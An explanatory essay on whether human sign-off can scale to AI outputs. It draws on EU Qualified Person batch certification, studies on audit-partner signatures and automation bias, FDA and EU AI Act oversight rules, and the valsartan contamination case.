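# Can a person certify every AI output? The evidence from pharmaceutical batch release

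## How a medicine batch is released, and the comparison with AI

In the European Union, a company may not sell a batch of medicine until a named expert, the Qualified Person (QP), has certified it. The QP certifies a batch by recording that it complies with the law, the terms of the medicine's approval, and good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required rules for making and testing medicines. The system dates from 1975 and applies to cheap painkillers as well as vaccines.

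Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to write documents, decide cases or change software often want a similar arrangement, in which a person checks the work and answers for it. AI systems can produce work much faster than people can read it, so that person may not be able to keep up. Batch release offers half a century of experience with one form of this problem, since a QP signs for far more tablets than anyone could examine. The question is which parts of the system would also work for AI outputs and which depend on facts about tablets.

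### One batch of tablets

A factory in the EU that makes 500 mg paracetamol tablets needs a manufacturing authorisation. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the main EU law on medicines for people, the company can get one only if it has at least one QP at its disposal. The medicine also needs a marketing authorisation, the official permission to sell it, which fixes how the company makes and tests it.

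Operators weigh the paracetamol and the other ingredients, blend them, form the powder into granules, dry the granules and press them into tablets. The resulting batch is a defined quantity of product that comes from one process and that the maker can expect to be uniform. The maker relies heavily on that uniformity, because measuring how much paracetamol a tablet contains usually means destroying the tablet. During the run, the operators take tablets from the press to check their weight and hardness. They enter the results in the batch record, along with the machine settings and the name of the person who did each step. At packing, one bulk batch may go into several kinds of carton, such as German and French ones. It then becomes several finished product batches, each of which needs its own certificate.

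The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU's GMP guide that deals with release, divides the process into three steps: a check of the batch's manufacture and testing, certification by a QP, and transfer to saleable stock.

Analysts first test a sample of the tablets in the laboratory against the finished product specification, the set of limits in the marketing authorisation. They can only infer the quality of the untested tablets. The Joint Professional Bodies, three British scientific societies that assess would-be QPs, also warn in *Qualified Persons involved in the manufacture of pharmaceuticals* (2025) that even subtle changes in ingredients or processing can badly affect a medicine's stability, or how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream, in ways that routine tests do not detect. Because of these limits on testing, someone also has to read the batch record.

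Suppose the record shows that the dryer ran for too long. This is a deviation, a recorded departure from the approved process or test method. Staff must investigate it, correct the cause and assess how it affected the tablets. If the tablets still meet their specification and staff judge any effect on quality, safety or efficacy to be negligible, the QP may certify the batch. The QP must also ensure that 21 points listed by the European Commission are covered, including matters beyond this batch such as audits of the manufacturing sites, the source of the ingredients, staff training and any open complaints.

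No QP does all of this alone. Ines Janssen of the manufacturer Baxter described how the work can be divided, in a paper published alongside John Taylor's *Qualified Person within the European Legislative Framework*. Specially trained employees review the batch record, laboratory supervisors sign the test reports, and quality assurance staff sign the reports on deviations. Only the last signature has to come from the QP. Janssen wrote before the current version of Annex 16, which also lets the QP delegate most of the checking. The QP then relies on the quality system, which consists of procedures, records, audits and trained staff.

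The second step, certification, produces a short certificate. It gives the medicine's name, strength and pack size, the batch number, the countries where the company will sell it, and the QP's name, signature and date. In one sentence, the QP certifies that all manufacturing stages complied fully with EU GMP and with the marketing authorisation. The certificate does not describe individual tablets. By signing, the QP takes on a legal responsibility for the batch. EU law also requires the QP to enter each certification in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years.

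Until certification, the company keeps the cartons in quarantine so that nobody can use them. The quarantine may be physical, such as a separate storage area with its own labels, or electronic, such as stock software that blocks the batch number. The company may ship uncertified cartons to another approved site, provided it keeps the safeguards in place. The third step, transfer to saleable stock, happens only after certification. If the transfer happens at a different site from the QP's, the European Commission expects a written agreement between the two sites, and the notice of certification must be formal and unambiguous.

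Many medicines take a longer route. If one company presses the tablets and another packs them, a QP at the first site signs a confirmation that its stage complied, and the certifying QP may rely on it. Tablets from outside the EU must also be fully analysed in a member state, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country that makes repeating the analysis unnecessary. Several QPs may therefore contribute to a certificate that only one of them signs.

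### Where the role came from, and who may hold it

European law on medicines began with Directive 65/65/EEC in 1965, and Directive 75/319/EEC introduced the QP ten years later. Britain already had its own system. In a paper published with Taylor's, the consultant Christopher Burgess traces that system to the thalidomide tragedy of the early 1960s, which led to the Medicines Act of 1968. The first British guide to GMP followed in 1971 and later helped shape the European one. In 2001 the EU combined many of its medicines directives into two, one for human and one for veterinary medicines, and the rules on the QP have been in Directive 2001/83/EC since then.

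These rules will soon move again, because the European Parliament approved a replacement on 25 November 2026, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), by the paediatric research network EPTRI. The replacement, Directive (EU) 2026/2649, enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028. The QP role looks secure. In a compromise text of February 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) kept the rule that a manufacturer must prove it has at least one QP. The conditions for becoming a QP move to an annex, but this brings candidates no real relief, according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a news item for GMP specialists.

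To certify batches, a candidate normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, from applied physics to toxicology. The candidate then needs at least two years of practical experience with authorised manufacturers, analysing medicines and carrying out the tests and checks that ensure their quality. Qualifying therefore usually takes about six years.

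Countries interpret the experience rule differently. *Authority uses Margin of Interpretation regarding Qualification as QP* explains that Danish regulators accept work in production or quality assurance, whereas German law requires two years in analysis. EU law does not require QPs to take a special course or an examination. The United Kingdom, which kept the role after leaving the EU, requires only one year of experience from pharmacists but has a stricter procedure. Candidates must find a sponsor who is already a QP, submit an application and then answer questions from a panel of assessors in person. The Joint Professional Bodies tell candidates to expect questions about kinds of medicine they have never worked on, because the assessors want someone who could act as QP at any licensed site after a suitable induction.

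According to *How to become a QP in the EU*, the national authority must still register anyone who passes such an assessment before they become a QP, and the position is tied to a particular manufacturing authorisation. An inspector can find the name of the person responsible for a batch, along with the site and date.

### What a person would sign for with AI

An output is one finished item from an AI system that a person could accept or reject on its own, such as a letter, a summary of a patient's notes, a decision on a loan application, or a change to a program's code. Sign-off is a person's recorded acceptance of responsibility for an AI output or action. If an employee skims a draft and sends it, but nobody records who accepted responsibility for it, there has been no sign-off.

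An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, rather than only returning one answer. It might search a company's files, run commands on a server, send a message and then choose its next step based on the reply. A person may have to approve an action before it happens, and quarantine is then more disruptive than it is for a finished letter, which can wait a few days for review. An agent that needs permission before every command does nothing while it waits, and nobody can inspect its later steps because they don't exist yet.

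The biggest difference from medicines is how much one signature covers. Suppose the paracetamol batch contains 300,000 tablets in 10,000 packs. One certificate releases them all. If an AI system writes 10,000 letters to customers, people usually take sign-off to mean that a person opens and approves each letter.

The QP can sign once for the whole batch because the tablets are nearly identical and share a history. If the blender failed to mix the powder properly, the fault probably affects many tablets, and a sample or the batch record has a fair chance of revealing it. Two letters written by the same AI model also share a history, but they may have no facts in common. The first can be right about a customer's refund while the second invents a refund for someone else. Some AI work is fairly uniform, and so closer to the tablets. If a fixed version of a model sorts one supplier's invoices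 into five categories under unchanging instructions, checking some invoices reveals a good deal about the others. Whether a batch certificate for AI makes sense depends largely on how much AI work resembles the invoices and how much resembles the letters.

The QP also has a written standard to certify against, because the marketing authorisation sets out in advance what the tablets must be. A company could write such a standard for the invoices, but the reviewer of a page of legal advice often has to work out what a correct answer would be while reading it, which is slow.

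### Three meanings of scale

People who ask whether human sign-off can "scale" may have different things in mind. A simple product separates them:

outputs covered = reviewers × certificates per reviewer × outputs per certificate

Suppose ten reviewers in an office each sign off 40 AI-written letters in an eight-hour day, with one signature per letter. That covers 400 letters a day, at 12 minutes per letter. The AI system then starts writing 40,000 letters a day.

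The office could demand more outputs per reviewer. Each reviewer would have to sign 4,000 letters a day, which leaves about seven seconds for each. Better software might make the reading quicker, and some letters need less care than others, but a hundredfold gain is a lot to hope for. At some speed the signature stops recording a judgement and records only that the letter passed across a screen. (Outputs per reviewer also go up when one signature covers several letters. It is clearer to keep the phrase for cases where every output still gets its own.)

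Another option is to find more reviewers, a thousand instead of ten. This keeps the 12 minutes, but money and the supply of competent people become the limits. EU law requires at least one QP per manufacturer and sets no maximum, and QPs can share responsibility for a batch under a formal agreement. But someone who starts a degree today won't be able to help for about six years. The first legislators faced this problem and made a transitional rule, which is still in the European Parliament and Council's 2001 directive. It allowed a member state to recognise certain people who had begun their studies before 21 May 1975 if they had done at least two years of production supervision or testing by 21 May 1985. The new profession therefore drew partly on people who were already doing the work.

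The remaining option is to cover more outputs with each certificate. The ten reviewers still sign 40 times a day, but each signature covers 100 letters. The medicines system reaches its volumes this way. A reviewer can't read 100 letters in 12 minutes, so they must rely on evidence about the process that produced the letters and on a close check of a few.

The medicines rules suggest how far such evidence can extend. When several imported finished batches come from the same bulk batch, the European Commission lets QPs base their decisions on laboratory tests of the first to arrive. The company must justify this with a documented risk assessment and show, among other things, that the samples represent all the finished batches and that nobody tampered with the goods in transit. This paperwork is meant to prove that the tablets have a common origin.

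The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* covers companies that want to combine several batches into one "super batch". Each original batch must still go through every test in the marketing authorisation, so combining them saves no testing. If a fault leads to a recall, the company should recall the whole super batch. Similarly, an office that approved 100 unrelated letters with one signature would still need evidence about every letter, and one bad letter would cast doubt on the other 99.

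## What the certifying person signs for

A QP's signature on a batch certificate matters because of two short articles in the EU's 2001 medicines directive. Article 51 sets out the QP's duty, and Article 52 deals with QPs who neglect it.

### The duty for each batch

Article 51 makes the QP responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch in line with national law and the marketing authorisation. This duty applies to every new batch, even after a hundred good batches of paracetamol tablets in a row.

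QPs usually work for the company whose batches they certify, as employees or contractors. Article 51 doesn't change this, so the QP has a public duty as well as the ordinary duties of a job. The company pays for certification but also benefits from it. Once an imported batch has passed the required analysis in one member state, the company can sell it in another without repeating the analysis, as long as control reports signed by the QP go with it.

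The QP certifies that a batch is what the marketing authorisation says it should be and that it was made properly. The European Commission places ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime on the company that holds the authorisation. If the approved formula itself turns out to be harmful, a QP who certified that the tablets matched it was still right to do so.

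Article 52 requires member states to ensure that QPs fulfil their duties, either through administrative measures or by subjecting them to a professional code of conduct. A state may also suspend a QP temporarily as soon as disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin, before anyone has established fault. The article sets no fines or prison terms. National law determines those, so the same careless signature could have different consequences in Denmark and Germany.

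Public cases can't show how often authorities use these powers, because Article 52 does not oblige a country to publish a suspension or tell other countries about it. Even a complete list of suspensions would not make the deterrent easy to measure. A short list might mean that QPs are careful, or that inspectors prefer to act against the company's authorisation rather than the individual.

### What the new directive changes

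The EU's replacement directive repeals the 2001 one (InfoEUROPA, *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano*, 2026), so Articles 51 and 52 will eventually be replaced. The Council of the EU's compromise text of February 2026, which member states' representatives endorsed on 6 March according to the legal commentary site Mondaq (2026), keeps their content. Article 153 repeats the batch duty and the register almost unchanged, and Article 154 does the same for the code of conduct and suspension.

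One addition would apply a suspension to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a QP who works for several companies could not lose the position at one and keep it at the others. Another would require both the company and the QP to ensure that the QP's practical experience suits the types of product the QP certifies.

The text also extends the QP's responsibilities to the small "decentralised" sites where some new medicines have to be finished, close to the patient. A central site oversees these sites, and its QP would have to supervise them, audit them regularly, visit them in person from time to time and send the authorities a yearly inventory of changes. The Council would require the resources for this work to be commensurate with the number of sites and what they do. The 2001 directive has no comparable rule linking a QP's resources to the amount of work. An office that multiplied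 its AI output but kept the same ten reviewers would fail a rule like the Council's.

### Three personal tasks and 21 others

In 2011 European inspectors set out to revise the European Commission's Annex 16, partly because countries disagreed about the minimum a QP must do personally when certifying a batch. The countries also disagreed about when a QP could rely on a statement from someone who was not a QP. The version that took effect in 2016 has a short list of what the QP must do personally.

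Before certifying a batch, the QP must personally ensure three things:

- the company's manufacturing authorisation permits the certification;
- any additional duties under national law have been met;
- the certification is in the register.

These establish that the right person is certifying and that an inspector can find the entry later, but none of them involves looking at a tablet, a test result or a batch record.

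Everything about the product itself falls among the 21 points that the QP must ensure but may delegate to trained staff or outside parties. These points range from the origin of the active substance to the arrangements for shipping the cartons. The test results must meet the finished product specification, and the batch records must be complete. Every process must remain in the validated state, meaning that it still matches the one the company tested and showed to work. Investigations into the batch must have gone far enough to support certification.

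For the paracetamol batch with the overlong drying time, the QP may read the conclusion of the investigation without repeating any of it. But the European Commission expects the QP to have detailed knowledge of the manufacturing steps they take responsibility for. The QP must also know about any deviation that might affect compliance and the outcome of any audit with a critical bearing on quality. When several QPs share responsibility for a batch, a written agreement has to settle who judges the effect of deviations, so that none of them assumes another has done it.

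The QP therefore delegates the checking but keeps the responsibility. This is reasonable only if the delegated checks work, and the Commission asks the QP to have "on-going assurance" that their reliance on the quality system is well founded. A company starts to provide that assurance by testing the process itself.

Under the medicines rules, a person can take responsibility for a product without personally doing every check. This is useful for thinking about AI because people often assume that a responsible signer must have read what they sign. A supervisor could answer for 10,000 AI-written letters without reading them, as a QP answers for 300,000 tablets, but only if somebody or something has checked what the supervisor hasn't. If the 21 delegated checks disappeared and only the three personal ones remained, the certificate would give almost no assurance about the batch, even though its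 wording would be the same.

### The power to refuse

A company may release a batch only after a QP has certified it, so a QP can stop a batch by declining to sign. The batch then stays in quarantine, and neither a sales director nor the chief executive can overrule the QP.

The rules on unexpected deviations do not let the QP certify tablets that fall outside their registered specification. The QP must use judgement when the tablets pass their tests but something went wrong during manufacture. Even after a favourable investigation, the rules say only that the QP "may consider" certifying them, so the QP can still refuse.

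The revised Annex 16 has no section on what a QP is expected to do when they cannot certify a batch, although the inspectors who planned the revision had listed this as a point that needed clarifying. It does not expressly prohibit a company from taking the batch to a second QP who might be more accommodating. It also does not cover the QP's place in the company hierarchy or independence from the head of production. Many people wanted guidance on both, but the inspectors left them out of the revision because they did not directly concern certification.

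Two duties on the company are the QP's main protection from commercial pressure. Both are in the 2001 directive, and the Council of the EU's compromise text keeps them. First, the company must enable the QP to do the job, for example by providing resources and access to the premises. The compromise text adds access to electronic systems and documents at decentralised sites. Second, if the company replaces a QP unexpectedly, for example because a manager dismissed one for refusing a batch, it must immediately tell the authority that inspects the factory.

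These protections have limits. The company has to report replacing a QP, but it doesn't need permission to do so. It also controls the QP's pay and promotion, and it can make a cautious QP's job difficult in less visible ways. The law also lets an individual who owns a manufacturing business act as its QP if they have the qualifications, so the person who can block a batch may be the same person who wants to sell it.

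Pressure to sign can come from patients' needs as well as from sales targets. The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* asked QPs whether they would be prepared to certify a batch if inspectors had formally declared that a site in the supply chain did not comply with GMP, but withholding the medicine would cause a shortage. The association wrote to nearly 1,800 members and 413 replied. Of these, 44% would certify the batch, rising to 60% if the medicine was critical, meaning that patients could suffer severe harm without it and had no suitable alternative. More than 90% thought they would need to contact the authorities first.

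Fewer than a quarter of the members answered, and people may act differently when a real batch is waiting. Still, the replies suggest that many QPs don't think refusal is always the safe option, and that they want to involve someone with a wider view of the risks. A reviewer of AI output may face the same problem, for instance if an AI system drafts urgent hospital discharge instructions and a backlog would leave patients without any. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the draft has no way to consult someone with that wider view.

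### The American alternative

In the United States, which has no QP, federal GMP regulations give the task to each company's quality control unit. The unit has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, procedures and finished medicines, and it must review the production records before the company releases a batch. It may be a large department or, in a small firm, one person. Its members need education, training and experience suited to their work, but the regulations do not require a four-year degree in one of a few specified subjects.

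Neither system allows a batch to be released until someone outside production has approved it. EU law assigns this duty to an individual whom an inspector can identify from the register. In the US, individuals also sign the records, but the regulations assign the duty to the quality control unit, and the company answers for the unit's failures.

Those failures can be basic. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026) is a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medicines regulator, to a small maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. Inspectors had found insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. The FDA addressed the letter to the owner and said the owner was responsible for the quality of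 the company's drugs, even those a contractor made.

American law can still hold individuals responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in one of its food warehouses. The statute he was convicted under also covers medicines. Park had delegated sanitation to others, but the court held that this did not excuse an executive whose position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation. It also accepted that a defendant could argue that they had been powerless to prevent it. Under this doctrine, blame depends on authority, so it may fall on the executive who decided how many people would check rather than on the person who signed the form.

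The comparison makes it hard to argue that medicines need a QP to be safe. Many factories supply both markets. Since 2019 the EU has also trusted American inspections enough that QPs need not repeat the laboratory analysis of most medicines imported from the United States, although a QP must still certify each batch. It is harder to tell from the outside what a QP adds to a competent quality unit, because a QP certifies every batch sold in the EU and there are no batches without one to compare.

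### Whether a personal signature improves checking

Company auditing provides a better test. A senior auditor, the engagement partner, leads a team that checks a company's accounts. The team samples transactions because there are too many to check. The partner is in a position similar to a QP's, relying on the team's work when approving an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Audit reports in Britain and America used to carry only the audit firm's name. Both countries then made the partner's name public, which lets researchers look for a change in the quality of audits.

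Britain acted first, requiring the partner to sign the audit report in their own name, on behalf of the firm, for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (John Carcello and Chan Li, 2013) compared audits before and after the change. Audit quality is difficult to observe directly, so the paper used several indirect signs. One was "abnormal accruals", the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flow nor its normal business explains, which can indicate that managers have manipulated the figures. Abnormal accruals fell after the change, fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they express reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with partners doing more work once their names were on the report, or charging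 more for the added risk.

The rule was introduced during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious and companies' profits were unusual, so its effect is hard to isolate. Comparisons with foreign companies help only if the crisis affected those companies in the same way.

In 2017 America adopted a weaker rule, under which the audit firm must name the partner in a public form but the partner does not personally sign the report. In *What's in a Name?*, Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues (2019) compared the change among companies affected by the rule with the change over the same period among unaffected companies, a difference-in-differences design that removes trends both groups share. They found little sign that naming the partner had improved audits. Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) had also failed to find an improvement in the Netherlands, where partners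 did have to sign.

The British result could be real, and the American one could reflect the difference between signing a report and appearing in a database. The Dutch result makes that explanation less convincing. Partners in all three countries may also have already had so much to lose, from lawsuits to their careers, that naming them publicly added little. If so, a signature could change behaviour more in AI sign-off, because an employee who approves AI-written letters usually has less at stake to begin with. The audit studies can't settle this, and together they give weak support for expecting a name alone to have much effect.

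People who design approval forms sometimes cite a more famous study, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino and colleagues, 2012). It reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In a field experiment covering 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top appeared to report about 2,400 more miles of driving, which would raise their premiums.

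The finding did not survive. In 2020 the original team, with two new colleagues, published six further experiments in which the effect failed to appear. In 2021 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Real annual mileages cluster around typical values, but in this file every distance from zero to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and then the numbers stopped. The journal retracted the paper that year. Moving the signature box to the top of an AI approval screen therefore has no good evidence behind it. (The insurance experiment would not have shown that signing beats not signing in any case, because everyone signed somewhere.)

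*Accountability and automation bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000) reports a laboratory study that is closer to the situation of someone checking a machine. Volunteers flew a simple flight simulator with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

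The volunteers were students in a short experiment, and someone who approves letters every day for a year may stop expecting to be questioned. But the result suggests that an office that wants accurate letters should hold its reviewers accountable for accuracy. If it tells them they are responsible for accuracy but questions them only when they miss the daily target of 400 letters, it has made them accountable for speed.

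### What regulators ask of people who approve AI output

The Purolea letter also contains one of the clearest demands for human sign-off on AI work. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records, the templates operators follow for every batch. When inspectors pointed out that the company had never done process validation, the testing that shows a manufacturing process works reliably, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned it.

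The FDA treated the failure to review the documents as a violation of an existing rule that requires the quality unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications. It did not object to the use of AI itself. If the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, someone authorized to act for the quality unit must check and approve "any output" of the agents, including their advice.

The warning letter applies to one company, which had stopped making drugs, but it indicates how the FDA reads a rule that applies to every drug manufacturer. The phrase "any output" is broad, but a person can reasonably read the documents in question. A master production record may run to dozens of pages, but it then governs every batch for years, so an expert who spends two days on it spends very little time per tablet. The requirement would be much harder to meet if the AI wrote a separate document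 for each customer.

As the owner's reply indicates, careful reading is not enough. The worst fault in the AI's work was an omission, and a reviewer who did not know that process validation was compulsory could have read every page carefully and approved them all. This is the practical argument for the QP's long training, because reviewers need to know what should be on the page to notice what is missing. Courts have seen a similar problem with lawyers who filed AI-written documents citing cases that did not exist.

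Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) instead requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

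Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor an AI system for assessing loans and step in when something looks wrong. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule in areas such as policing and border control. Legislators reserved item-by-item approval for a case where the matches are few enough to check and a mistake could lead to someone's arrest.

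These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU legislators negotiated in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

Neither regulator has created a Qualified Person (QP) role for AI. The FDA wants a person to clear the output but does not say how much time or what qualifications that person needs. The AI Act requires competence and authority, but Article 14 does not create a certificate or register that an inspector could use to find out who accepted a particular decision.

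### Blame without control

Some critics think that adding a signature would make matters worse. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. The blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

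One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised because the autopilot normally did it. They made serious mistakes. Elish argues that the system's design had helped make such mistakes likely, while public attention focused on the pilots.

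The reviewer who must sign 4,000 AI-written letters a day is an even plainer case. At seven seconds a letter, they can't catch a refund the AI invented, and they had no say in the choice of model or the size of the workload. If the refund causes trouble, the record will show that they approved it. The company can name someone to an angry customer, but its letters are no better than before. Sign-off may even reduce safety here, because managers who believe a person is checking everything have less reason to pay for other controls.

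Qualified Persons (QPs) certify that all manufacturing stages complied fully, although other people did most of the checking. An operator who falsifies a weight in the batch record can therefore make an honest QP's certificate untrue.

A defender of personal liability can reply that it gives the QP the authority to refuse. A QP whose career depends on what they sign has a strong motive to ask for a missing test result, and the company has an equally strong motive to provide it because it can't sell the batch without the signature. On this view, the QP gets time, records and a hearing from senior managers because the QP is personally liable.

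The reply is right that liability gives the QP a motive to use their authority, but that authority comes from other rules. The law bans the sale of uncertified batches, requires the company to give the QP what they need for the job, and ensures that the regulator hears about a sudden replacement. Without those rules, a worried QP could only complain. The *Park* case also bases liability on power, since an executive's power to prevent a violation justifies the conviction and real powerlessness is a defence.

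An office that wants its letter reviewers to resemble QPs should therefore give them the power to refuse letters before it asks for their signatures. Its software would have to hold every letter until someone released it. Managers could no longer release letters themselves, and reviewers would need enough time to find reasons to refuse. A company can write these rules into its procedures, but it can also delete them a week later if the backlog reaches 40,000 letters, without having to tell a regulator.

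## Relying on a tested process

Reviewers who can refuse a letter still need a way to tell which letters to refuse. A QP has to judge 300,000 paracetamol tablets, and the laboratory has tested very few of them. Most of the QP's confidence in the rest comes from evidence that the process makes good tablets and that the operators ran it this time as they did when engineers tested it. The QP's assurance has to be "on-going", so the factory must keep producing that evidence.

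### How a factory shows that a process works

Before it sells any tablets, the factory validates its process by making full-scale batches and showing that they reliably meet the specification. Engineers first work out which settings matter. If the blender runs too briefly, some parts of the powder contain more paracetamol than others. If the dryer leaves too much moisture, the powder sticks to the press. The engineers set limits for each setting. Operators then make several batches under normal conditions while analysts take far more samples than usual, for instance from ten places in the blender.

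Annex 15 of the EU's GMP guide, which covers validation, generally accepts three successful batches in a row as a minimum. That would be weak evidence by itself, since a process that spoiled one batch in five would still produce three good batches in a row about half the time. The factory can rely on three because it also has many measurements from within each batch and a good physical explanation of why blending for long enough mixes the powder.

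The evidence applies only while the process stays the same, so the factory also needs change control, a procedure for assessing changes before anyone makes them. Suppose the production manager wants a larger blender. Specialists in production, testing and quality assess how it could affect the tablets. The company may have to make new validation batches, and if the marketing authorisation describes the old blender, it may also need the regulator's approval. For every later batch, the European Commission expects the QP to ensure that staff have evaluated the effect of any such change and finished any extra tests it required.

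Some problems develop without anyone deciding to change anything, as when a seal wears out or a new operator learns a bad habit from an experienced one. So the QP must also ensure that staff are trained, that the factory keeps inspecting itself, and that tests on stored tablets from earlier batches still support the shelf life. Companies review each product regularly, normally once a year, to look for trends that nobody would notice in a single batch record.

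### Sites the QP has never seen

The QP knows less about what happens at other companies. The paracetamol may come from one country and the starch from another, while a contractor packs the tablets. The QP should have a document, preferably a diagram, that shows every company in this chain, including subcontractors for critical steps.

Within the EU, each manufacturing site must have its own QP. The packing site's QP confirms, and takes responsibility for, only the stages that a written agreement between the sites assigns to the packer. The certifying QP may instead accept responsibility for the whole batch. Either way, the final certificate covers every stage, so the certifying QP is responsible for any stage that the sites' agreements miss.

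A factory in China that makes the active substance has no QP to sign a confirmation, so the European QP depends on audits. The auditors may come from an outside firm. Their report should describe in detail the areas they examined, and the QP should ensure that someone has assessed and approved it in writing. The company repeats the audit at intervals based on risk. But an audit usually lasts only a few days, and auditors can more easily check whether a site follows its procedures than discover that a procedure is wrong.

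The rules for imported medicines require a company to keep checking a distant site it relies on. The company may let a factory outside the EU take the laboratory samples before shipping, provided it compares them with samples taken after arrival. Even when the two agree, the company must keep testing randomly chosen samples taken after arrival and treat any unexpected result as a possible quality defect. An office that uses AI to write letters could similarly have a second person check a small random sample of the approved letters from scratch.

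### How contaminated valsartan passed every test

Valsartan is a common medicine for high blood pressure. Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, in Linhai, China, made the active substance and sold it to companies that turned it into tablets. In November 2011 it approved a new manufacturing process that would increase yield and lower costs, according to PharmaCompass' *Valsartan may have been contaminated since 2011* (2018).

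The new process also made N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), one of a family of chemicals called nitrosamines. NDMA probably causes cancer in people. The process used a solvent, dimethylformamide, that can break down into dimethylamine. Workers later added nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent, and in acid, nitrite reacts with dimethylamine to form NDMA.

Change control exists to catch this kind of problem. PharmTech's *FDA Hits Valsartan Manufacturer with Warning Letter* reports that the FDA later concluded the company had not adequately assessed whether the new process could form impurities that damage DNA, and had not considered whether it needed new test methods to detect them. The specification for valsartan set no limit for NDMA, so laboratories did not test for it. Batches kept meeting every requirement on the list, and QPs in the EU went on certifying the tablets for years.

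Inspections did not reveal the NDMA either. *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) describes reports that FDA inspectors sent to the plant in November 2016 and May 2017. The inspectors had found defects in how the plant managed quality, but it kept supplying valsartan.

A customer finally noticed the contamination. *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), a warning letter the FDA sent in November 2018, reports that the company received a complaint on 6 June that year about an unknown peak in a test of its valsartan. The customer's analysts had been checking for leftover solvents with an instrument that separates a sample into its components and draws a peak for each. The unknown peak turned out to be NDMA.

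Recalls began in July. Zhejiang Huahai investigated and concluded that only one of its valsartan processes caused the contamination, but the FDA then found NDMA in valsartan from a process that did not use the suspect solvent. FDAnews' *FDA Blasts Zhejiang Huahai for Failing to Investigate Contamination Fully* reports that on 28 September the agency put the factory on an import alert, which allows officials to stop its products at the border. The FDA did not close its warning letter until 2021.

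By then the problem had spread well beyond one factory. The worldwide recall grew to include two related medicines, losartan and irbesartan, from at least ten companies, according to GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021). In 2019 companies also recalled the heartburn medicine ranitidine because it contained NDMA. European regulators eventually told every company selling chemically made human medicines to check them for nitrosamines, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

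The risk to each patient was small. EMA calculated a theoretical worst case in which a patient taking the most contaminated valsartan was exposed to NDMA from 2012 to 2018 and to a related impurity, NDEA, from 2011 to 2015. It estimated 29.5 extra cancers per 100,000 such patients, or about one in 3,400, compared with a lifetime cancer risk of about one in two. The estimate was still nearly 30 times the one in 100,000 that regulators use to set limits for such impurities.

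People disagreed about whether the company should have foreseen the problem. In its warning letter, the FDA decided that following "current industry practice" was no excuse. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* points out that the agency's leaders had earlier suggested otherwise. The FDA's later view seems better, because chemists had known for decades that nitrite reacts with such amines. But many competent people, including auditors, inspectors and QPs, had failed to connect that knowledge to valsartan.

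The European review of the sartans ended in April 2019 with new manufacturing requirements, as EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* explains. A separate lessons-learnt exercise followed in June 2020. GMP-Verlag's *Nitrosamines* lists its recommendations, which included more guidance on controlling impurities, sampling, GMP and the responsibilities of each company in a supply chain. PharmTech's *Tackling Serious Impurities* notes that the recommendations also covered impurities other than nitrosamines. The regulators kept the QP and the certificate, and concentrated on making companies examine more carefully how a process could go wrong.

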